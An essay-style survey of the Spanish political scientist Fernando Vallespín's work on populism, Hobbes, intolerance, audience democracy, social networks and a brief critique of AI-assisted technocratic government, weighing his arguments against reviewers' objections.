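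Vallespín and Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán constructed an "ideal type" of populism, a deliberately simplified model with ten features, against which real movements can be compared. Nicolás de Navascués explains their reasoning in a review headed *Fernando Vallespín y Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán, Populismos* (2019). The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde regards populism as a "thin" ideology, one with few ideas of its own that attaches itself to a fuller ideology such as socialism or nationalism. Vallespín and Martínez-Bascuñán preferred to call it a "logic of political action" because they thought its central idea, the people, was too vague to count as an ideology.

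Mudde can answer that this vagueness is what he means by "thin". But if populism is a method rather than an ideology, politicians can adopt it and drop it without believing in it, and it can spread even to parties that reject everything populists want. Vallespín thought this was already happening. In the interview he said he worried less about populist parties winning than about established parties adopting their language. Zamitiz Gamboa (2019), in *Fernando Vallespín y Máriam M. Bascuñán, Populismos*, quotes a related passage from the book about how established parties had begun to present themselves as the ones that were not populist, and had thereby accepted the dividing line that suited their opponents.

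The Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau, who approved of the method, gave the fullest account of how it works. Suppose that unemployed graduates, evicted families and hospital patients have little in common except that the government ignores their complaints. A movement can unite them by blaming one enemy for all their troubles and rallying them behind a word such as "the people" or "change", which is vague enough for each group to read its own demand into it. Laclau called this link between demands a "chain of equivalence". It is a way of framing who the people are. Vallespín and Martínez-Bascuñán objected that the movement ends up expelling anyone whose demand does not fit.

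The Spanish party Podemos is their clearest example, because its leaders had studied the theory before they applied it. Pablo Iglesias and Íñigo Errejón knew the work of Laclau and his collaborator Chantal Mouffe, and the writings of Antonio Gramsci on which it draws. They used television to present politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a privileged caste. Vallespín and Martínez-Bascuñán argue that the existing party system then made this strategy harder to sustain. Once Podemos was in parliament, with rivals on either side, it had to take a position on the left and could no longer claim so easily to speak for everyone.

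They explained the rise of populism by several causes that reinforced each other. Globalisation and the crisis of 2008 had hurt many people in rich countries. The book reproduces a well-known graph by the economist Branko Milanovic, showing that incomes grew strongly in the middle of the world distribution and at the very top, but hardly at all for much of the working and lower middle class of the rich world. Resentment also grew because people feared the future, the gap in values between generations was widening, political parties no longer seemed to represent anyone, and the public sphere no longer gave citizens a common set of facts. They saw populism more as a consequence of democracy's crisis than as its cause.

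They also cited the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris, who found that since the 1960s the average vote for populist parties in European national elections had risen from 5.1 to 13.2 per cent, and their share of seats from 3.8 to 12.8 per cent. Despite this large increase, populist parties were still far from a majority in most countries. Vallespín had made the same point in December 2016, though he was too confident about Germany, which he considered immune. The Alternative für Deutschland entered the federal parliament the following September with 12.6 per cent of the vote.

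In *Dificultades teóricas ante la transformación contemporánea de la política*, Sánchez Madrid (2018) objected that the book discusses Podemos in the same chapter as Marine Le Pen, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland. In her view, this puts a party that had drawn disaffected young people into politics on the same level as racist and authoritarian ones. She also thought the authors judged new forms of politics by the standards of the old parties, and treated changes in communication as a threat when they might also be an opportunity.

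With this definition, Vallespín and Martínez-Bascuñán can partly reply that movements can share a method and have opposite aims. But the aims matter a great deal once a party is in power, and they say the best way to describe populism is to look at what populists do in office. Orbán had governed Hungary for seven years by then, while Podemos had not yet entered a national government, so by that standard they had much less evidence about Podemos.

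By the same standard, the book's limited attention to Latin America is a more serious gap. The authors say at the outset that they will not pay the region special attention because its populism is peculiar, and de Navascués complains that they keep referring to it anyway. Latin America has had more populist governments than Europe, from Juan Perón's in Argentina to Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela, and so offers the most evidence of what they do in office. De Navascués's other criticism, that the book neglects Jacques Lacan's psychoanalytic ideas, matters less. Laclau used them, but one can judge his political strategy without them.

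Errasti (2018), in *La dificultad de abarcar el fenómeno de «los populismos»*, thought the authors too categorical about Podemos, Hungary and the Catalan independence movement. He also found it odd that two writers with cosmopolitan sympathies had studied populism almost entirely country by country, and he wanted proposals for dealing with the inequality and weak representation that they blamed for it. Their last chapter does recommend a republican idea of democracy, and Vallespín had said in the interview that the only effective answers were global governance and closer European integration, but neither amounts to a plan. Voters who feel that decisions are made too far away would also need persuading that more of them should be made in Brussels.

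### Hobbes and the power to define

In *Política y verdad en el Leviatán de Thomas Hobbes* (2021), Vallespín returned to the author he had studied since the 1980s, now with the war of definitions in mind. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in the years around the English Civil War, and Vallespín stressed how much Hobbes blamed the conflict on words. In Hobbes's view, preachers and politicians twisted terms to suit their interests, and people then fought over them. If everyone may decide what "justice" or "liberty" means, no argument can end a quarrel, because the two sides do not agree on what they are arguing about. Hobbes therefore wanted the sovereign to keep the peace and also fix the meaning of disputed words. According to Fernández Leost, Vallespín calls this role the "great definer".

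Religion shows why Hobbes thought this necessary. His state relies on the fear of death, but a church can promise eternal life and threaten damnation, and someone who fears hell more than execution will obey a priest before a king. Hobbes therefore made the sovereign the only authorised interpreter of Scripture, so that no subject could appeal to God against the law, but he did not try to refute religion itself.

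Vallespín was also interested in a contradiction in how Hobbes wrote *Leviathan*. Hobbes used a scientific method and distrusted eloquence, yet he filled the book with metaphors, named it after a biblical sea monster, and gave it a frontispiece in which a crowned giant made of hundreds of small bodies towers over an almost empty city. Quentin Skinner had described the book as a work of rhetoric for such reasons, but Vallespín did not go so far. He thought the deductive argument stands without the images, and that Hobbes added them because he wanted to win a public quarrel and knew that proof alone would not move his readers.

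Fernández Leost's main objection is to Vallespín's liberal reading of Hobbes. Liberals normally take religious disputes out of politics by making faith a private matter, whereas Hobbes handed them to the state. A defender of this reading can reply that Hobbes lets the sovereign control only public worship and teaching, not inner belief, which nobody can command. This narrows the disagreement but does not remove it, because liberals want to protect the right to teach and worship in public.

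Fernández Leost raises a further difficulty that affects Vallespín's other books. He asks whether the claim that democracy is government by opinion is itself an opinion or a truth. If it is only an opinion, nobody has to accept it, but if it is a truth, democracy depends on at least one thing that is not up for debate. Vallespín needs the second answer because, although he rejected the economists who acted as great definers during the Greek crisis, he also wanted citizens to share some facts and rules, and somebody has to defend those.

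### *La sociedad de la intolerancia*

His other book of 2021, *La sociedad de la intolerancia*, is about those shared rules. In the introduction, Vallespín (2021) argues that the worst threat to democracy is the slow loss of the habits that allow people who disagree to live together, above all tolerance, rather than populist strongmen. He argues that this loss also makes populism easier. In *Populismos* he had put more weight on economic and political causes. Here he mentions inequality, migration and technology as likely reasons but does not examine them.

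He defines tolerance fairly strictly. People can tolerate only what they dislike, since nobody needs to tolerate what leaves them indifferent. Tolerance also differs from freedom of expression, because the law can guarantee everybody's right to speak even in a country where people treat anyone who disagrees as an enemy. A tolerant person may criticise an opinion harshly but still respects whoever holds it.

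Vallespín opens with two incidents in Madrid from March 2021. The central government's delegate there refused to authorise the International Women's Day demonstration because of the pandemic. Irene Montero, the equality minister and a member of Podemos, said that this criminalised feminism, although the delegate belonged to the Socialist party, her party's coalition partner. Days later the conservative regional government stopped her from giving a talk on such subjects at a secondary school, saying that pupils needed protection from indoctrination. Vallespín faults both sides for treating their own position as the only legitimate one and dissent as a kind of wrongdoing. He thinks the school should have shown its pupils the range of views and let them form their own.

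The two cases differ somewhat under his own definitions. Montero was intolerant in attributing bad motives to people who disagreed with her, but she silenced nobody. The regional government used its power to keep a speaker out of a school, which also raises a question of free expression.

The rest of the introduction describes how disagreement in a society turns into exclusion. People lose a shared description of the world, and with it any basis for negotiating their differences. They then turn political opinions into moral ones and stop listening to criticism, because it is much harder to compromise with what they see as evil than over something like tax rates. Opinions become part of group identity, so anyone who questions them seems to attack the group. At that point it makes sense to silence opponents instead of answering them, which is how Vallespín understands "cancel culture". He adds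 that commentators have an incentive to make matters worse. In his experience, a column that attacks one side spreads much further than one that makes distinctions, and a writer who criticises both sides gets abuse from both.

Vallespín anticipates the objection that people have always insulted each other over politics and that the internet only lets everybody see it. He answers that he does not object to harsh criticism, but to the loss of respect for those who disagree. That explains what he means by intolerance but does not show that it has increased, which would require long-running surveys like the CIS barometer. He admits that no studies cover everything he means by tolerance. Measures of polarisation capture only a symptom, and he is unsure how much weight to give surveys that ask people whether they feel free to speak. For this reason he calls the book an essay and addresses it to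 ordinary citizens.

He ends the introduction by asking whether Western countries are becoming "post-liberal". He uses "illiberal" for states where the government has already curbed the courts or the press, and "post-liberal" for those where these institutions still work but fewer people hold the attitudes that support them. He concedes that the distinction is artificial but defends it as a way to notice the danger in time.

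## The El País column and his writing on digital technology, 2000 to 2026

### The column

Vallespín started his column in El País in October 2000, the year *El futuro de la política* came out, and wrote it every two weeks until he took over the CIS in May 2004. He resumed it in December 2008 and went weekly in 2018, according to the list of works at the Real Academia de Ciencias Morales y Políticas, whose last entries date from 2019. If he never missed a column, he had written about 330 by the end of 2017, and at a weekly pace he would need a little more than six years to write as many again. In 2014 he also edited and introduced *Corrupción y política*, Javier Pradera's book on corruption and the costs of democracy. Pradera, a former head of the newspaper's opinion pages, had died three years earlier.

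In *Un momento de cambio socio-político vertiginoso. ¿Hemos entrado en una nueva era?*, Vallespín Oña (2025) repeats the argument of one of his columns. He says that when he began his career, political scientists studied how dictatorships became democracies and how new democracies became established. Now that he is near the end of his career, they have to study the opposite process, and they ask how to stop democracies from getting worse or dying rather than how to improve them.

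Vallespín had seen Spain's transition to democracy at close range. His first article came out in 1979, the year after Spaniards approved the constitution that followed Franco's dictatorship, and Spain soon became a standard case for scholars of such transitions. They called a democracy "consolidated" once everyone with a serious chance of power accepted elections as the only way to get it. Vallespín applies the concept to authoritarian rule, asking how it can become consolidated in a country that still holds elections.

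He calls the result "competitive authoritarianism", a term from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. In such a system, opposition parties still compete in elections, but the government gradually weakens the safeguards that make the contest fair. In June 2025, Vallespín thought Viktor Orbán's Hungary was perhaps the best case to study. He feared that Donald Trump had already turned the United States into such a system, though he thought the country could still reverse the change.

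The column makes transitions to democracy and democratic decline sound more alike than they are. A transition usually has a date that everyone can recognise, such as Spain's first free election in June 1977, but decline often has none because each step may be small and legal. Scholars can therefore agree on what a government has done and still disagree about whether the country remains a democracy. This makes decline, the newer subject, harder to study, and it is also harder for a columnist to warn about it at the right moment.

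Both sides in such a dispute can appeal to democracy. A government with a majority claims to carry out the voters' will, while its critics defend the courts and rights that limit what a majority may do. Vallespín considers this tension inevitable and wrote about it in "El centauro democrático" ("The Democratic Centaur"), a February 2025 essay for the magazine *Nueva Revista*.

### From the public sphere to social networks

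Vallespín's interest in digital media grew out of his work on the public sphere. He published an article on the crisis of the public sphere in 2000 and a chapter on "media democracy" as a new public space in 2003. In 2009 he wrote about the "new virtual community" for *Telos*, a Spanish journal on communication and technology.

He returned to *Telos* in late 2011, after the 15-M protests, to coordinate a set of articles on social networks and democracy. In the title of his introduction, he asked whether the networks had brought "a qualitative change". He then wrote a chapter on transparency and what he called "a culture of data". In 2015 he coordinated another set of articles, on managing democracy in the digital environment, and contributed a four-page article on politics and the new networks.

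By 2017 he had at least a partial answer to the question of 2011. DigitalES (2017), Spain's digital industry association, reported a breakfast talk in which he said that Spain and similar societies had moved from a democracy of parties to a democracy of audiences. He took the idea from Bernard Manin, whose book he had translated in 1998, though social networks only partly fit it.

### Manin's audience and Vallespín's

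Manin argues that some features of representative government have stayed the same since the eighteenth century. Voters choose their rulers at regular intervals, the rulers keep some freedom to decide for themselves, citizens may criticise them, and public decisions have to go through debate. But whom voters choose and where the debate takes place have changed. In a party democracy, many people vote for the same party all their lives because it represents their class or religion, and they often read its newspaper. The important bargaining takes place within and between parties.

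In an audience democracy, people vote differently from one election to the next, depending on the candidates and what seems to be at stake. Politicians therefore have to decide which differences among voters to emphasise. A candidate might fight an election over taxes, immigration or the powers of the regions, and each choice would divide the same electorate differently. Candidates propose a division, watch the polls and try another if the first does badly. Manin compares them to actors on a stage because they take the initiative and the public can only react.

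In August 2026 Vallespín told Cayuela Gally (2026), in *Fernando Vallespín*, that polarisation in Spain runs from the top down and that somebody has constructed it, as one would expect if politicians choose the lines of division. In *La sociedad de la intolerancia* he had worried mainly about the habits of people who no longer tolerate disagreement. The two views are compatible, because politicians can exploit a hostility that they did not create. Surveys could help to show whether the politicians or the public's intolerance matters more. If voters' opinions on policy have moved apart much less than their feelings about each other's parties, that would support the top-down view.

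Social networks are harder to fit into Manin's scheme. He had radio and television in mind, and he thought they gave people of all parties much the same information. He contrasted the Dreyfus affair of the 1890s, when French readers got different facts from different newspapers, with Watergate, when Americans disagreed about President Nixon but largely agreed on what had happened. In this respect, Manin's audience was better informed than the loyal party voters before it.

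Vallespín describes nearly the reverse. According to DigitalES, he said that the networks had given people access to unlimited versions of reality, and that people had lost their "common public world" as a result. The traditional press used to be a gatekeeper, deciding what was news. Once anyone could publish, both the press and those in power lost much of their authority. He called this a general crisis of intermediation, meaning that fewer people now rely on parties, newspapers or experts to sort and explain events for them.

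The politics Vallespín describes has the personal leaders and changeable voters of an audience democracy, but its citizens disagree about the facts, as readers of the old party press did. This is worse than either of Manin's last two stages. A party newspaper had an organisation behind it that could negotiate with its rivals, but nobody can negotiate on behalf of a few thousand online accounts.

Social networks also change the audience because, as Vallespín noted, speakers can no longer be clearly separated from listeners. The 15-M protests began with a call that spread online without the backing of an established party, and politicians, unusually, had to react to the public. DigitalES presents audience democracy as a direct result of social networks, but Manin published his account in the 1990s, before these networks existed. It makes more sense to say that television created the audience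 and that social networks later fragmented it and let its members speak publicly.

### The fight for attention

In the same talk Vallespín described a "fierce fight" for attention among thousands of people on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. The fight is fierce because the amount of attention hardly grows when the number of speakers does. Suppose a million people each spend half an hour a day on political news. Five newspapers and broadcasters sharing those 500,000 hours would average 100,000 each, while ten thousand accounts would average 50. Anyone who wants more has to take it from somebody else, and an insult often does this better than a careful distinction, a complaint Vallespín later made about the reception of his own columns.

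He added that everything now ages faster, and that a trending topic does not last an afternoon. This affects politics as well as journalism. A parliamentary inquiry or a court may need months to establish what a minister did, and by then the public has moved on. He also returned to his December 2016 point about unpunished lies, and called this the "qualitative" change.

He also blamed resentment, which he called the dominant passion of the time. Everybody wants recognition but not everybody gets it, so people turn on the elites who have it. He thought this makes sense only in societies that preach equality. A medieval peasant had little reason to compare himself with his lord, but a citizen who has learned that all are equal may take another person's fame as an affront. Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar observation about envy in democracies in the 1830s. Social networks make the comparison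 constant and numerical.

This explanation is a little too convenient for the elites. Vallespín's own Greek example gives people a better reason to be angry with them. Some people who attack elites want fame, but others want a say. A government that treats people who want a say as if they wanted fame will only make them angrier.

Despite all this, he did not condemn the technology. He called its results ambivalent and compared it to a sword, which can be used to defend the weak or to commit murder. The comparison fits a social network less well than a tool that does nothing until somebody picks it up, because the network's owners decide what each user sees first and earn more the longer people stay. If everybody is competing for attention, the rules of that competition matter as much as the participants' intentions.

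He thought the biggest challenge was in education. Memory had become less important, he said, and pupils needed to learn to use the tools that give access to knowledge without losing their ability to think critically. But people judge a claim partly by comparing it with what they already know, so a pupil who remembers nothing about the Civil War will have trouble recognising a false account of it, however well they can search.

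### Whether a new era has begun

Vallespín presented the paper *Un momento de cambio socio-político vertiginoso* ("A Moment of Dizzying Socio-Political Change") to the academy on 10 June 2025. He offered it as raw material for a debate and put a question mark in the title, because he thought that people living through events are too close to them to diagnose them soundly. He also warned that others had announced the end of an age before. The historian Eric Hobsbawm dated the end of the twentieth century to the collapse of Soviet communism, and later writers moved it to the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic, which Vallespín said people now hardly remember.

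Vallespín thought it was new that several crises now made each other worse. The historian Adam Tooze calls this a "polycrisis", in which the combined effect is greater than the sum of the parts and solving one problem may worsen another. Vallespín thought that Europe, for example, had to prepare for a future without American military protection while staying prosperous against stronger competition, and money governments spend on weapons can't go to research or pensions.

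Vallespín said that politics was heading towards a "post-liberal era" that had not yet arrived. In 2021 he had distinguished "post-liberal" from "illiberal", but in 2025 he used "post-liberal" to cover both, along with the breakdown of the international order, which made the term catchier but less precise.

In international politics, he saw the rules and institutions of the post-war period giving way to the whims of strongmen in Washington, Moscow and Beijing. He thought Trump had sped up changes already under way, and was most puzzled that Americans had elected him again when he had never hidden his intentions. He quoted the Bulgarian political scientist Ivan Krastev, who says the United States gave up liberalism in 2025 as the Soviet Union gave up communism in 1989, each abandoning what had defined it.

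Vallespín Oña then gives the case against his own thesis. He writes that Trump often backs down, that nobody could yet tell what he would do about NATO or tariffs, and that a later president of either party might restore much of what existed in 2024, so the outcome depends on American voters. This is a large concession, because a change that one election could reverse hardly amounts to a new era. His better argument is that allies who have seen the United States change sides once will plan for it to happen again, whoever wins.

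### Three attitudes to democracy

He thought the familiar contrast between established and populist parties no longer explained enough about politics within democracies. He proposed three attitudes as ideal types, which real parties can combine. He and Martínez-Bascuñán had used the same method for populism.

Defenders of the status quo want to protect the courts, rights and free press against majority excesses. Vallespín assumed everybody in the room shared this position. He called its strategy Hobbesian because its supporters have lost the confidence of the 1990s and now mainly hope to avoid something worse. For Hobbes, the greatest evil was the war that follows when the state collapses, whereas these liberals fear what a strong state might do to them.

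Vallespín called the nostalgic wish to return to national borders, traditional values and an ethnically uniform society "retrotopia". He found it in most of Europe's national populists and in Trump's movement, which had taken over the whole Republican party. He saw it as a reaction to globalisation, European integration and migration, and in 2000 he had explained the return of local and national identities in much the same way.

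He was most interested in an attitude he called *rupturismo*, the wish to break the system and build another. He took the idea from the American editor Alana Newhouse, whose article "Everything Is Broken" began with the failures of American health care. She wanted communities to rebuild institutions from below, but the label "brokenism" has since spread to people with very different plans. Vallespín's examples included Javier Milei, the Argentine president who campaigned with a chainsaw, and the technology investors Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He thought the quarrel between Musk and Trump, then a few days old, showed how badly this attitude fits with nostalgia.

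He recognised a much milder version on the centre-left. In *Abundance* (2025), the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that progressives drive voters to the populists by promising a great deal and failing to deliver it. Their best-known example is California's high-speed railway, still unfinished decades after planning began. Vallespín agreed that vetoes and procedures can keep a democracy from acting. But some of those procedures protect people's rights, and he worried that reformers would remove these protections along with the delays.

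This led him to suggest that democratic capitalism may have beaten Soviet socialism in 1989 because it worked better, rather than because it was morally better and people longed for freedom, as liberals like to believe. If so, liberals cannot count on their principles to win the next contest between political systems. In the 1990s many people expected even China to become democratic, but now some reformers want democracies to learn from China that results matter more than legitimacy.

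They have a better reply than he gave them. Democracies were effective partly because voters, courts and newspapers could tell a government that it was making a mistake, and Soviet planners had no such checks. A government that removes these checks to act faster may build a railway sooner, but it will also take longer to find out if nobody uses it.

He drew on *Verlust* ("Loss", 2024) by the German sociologist Andreas Reckwitz to explain why these attitudes attract people. In Reckwitz's account, modern societies justify the losses that change brings, such as a dying trade or a vanished neighbourhood, by promising that life will get better. When people stop believing the promise, they feel the losses more and have no shared story to make sense of them. Populists then win support by dwelling on what has gone. Vallespín added that established politicians make this easier by promising more than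 they can deliver, while those who want to break the system offer a future close to science fiction. He ended by admitting that he did not know how this would develop.

### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

His claims about artificial intelligence in the 2025 paper are brief but strong. Borrowing from Marx, he says that any analysis of social change should begin with its material base, as the industrial revolution shows. He then asserts that AI has put society in a situation "qualitatively different" from the earlier digital revolution. He only suspects that this amounts to a new era. He expects the systematic use of AI to clearly separate a before from an after, but he leaves that judgement to specialists and future historians and moves on to politics.

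This leaves a gap in the argument. If the material base comes first, AI should explain some of the political changes, but he mostly gives other causes, such as migration, lost confidence in progress and broken promises. Most of these were at work before AI was widely used, and his account of the nostalgics hardly depends on AI.

AI does matter to the people who want to break the system. Vallespín says some of them find support in writers like Curtis Yarvin, an open opponent of democracy, and favour a government of technical experts that relies on AI and answers to the most capable. He thinks the technology magnates would rather keep liberal democracy as a façade and change everything behind it. He calls the result a "silicon cage", after the "iron cage" in which Max Weber thought modern economic life had trapped people.

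He does not develop the image, but his 2012 argument that experts cannot replace voters also counts against such a government. An AI system might predict the revenue from a 30 or 40 per cent tax far better than any ministry, but it could not show that Rawls was right to care most about the poorest person or that Nozick was wrong to call the tax an injustice.

Supporters of government by AI can answer that elected politicians would still choose the aims and machines would only carry them out. That may be enough for issuing permits or scheduling trains. But a system that allocates hospital beds has to weigh old patients against young ones, and an instruction from parliament to be efficient doesn't specify how it should do that.
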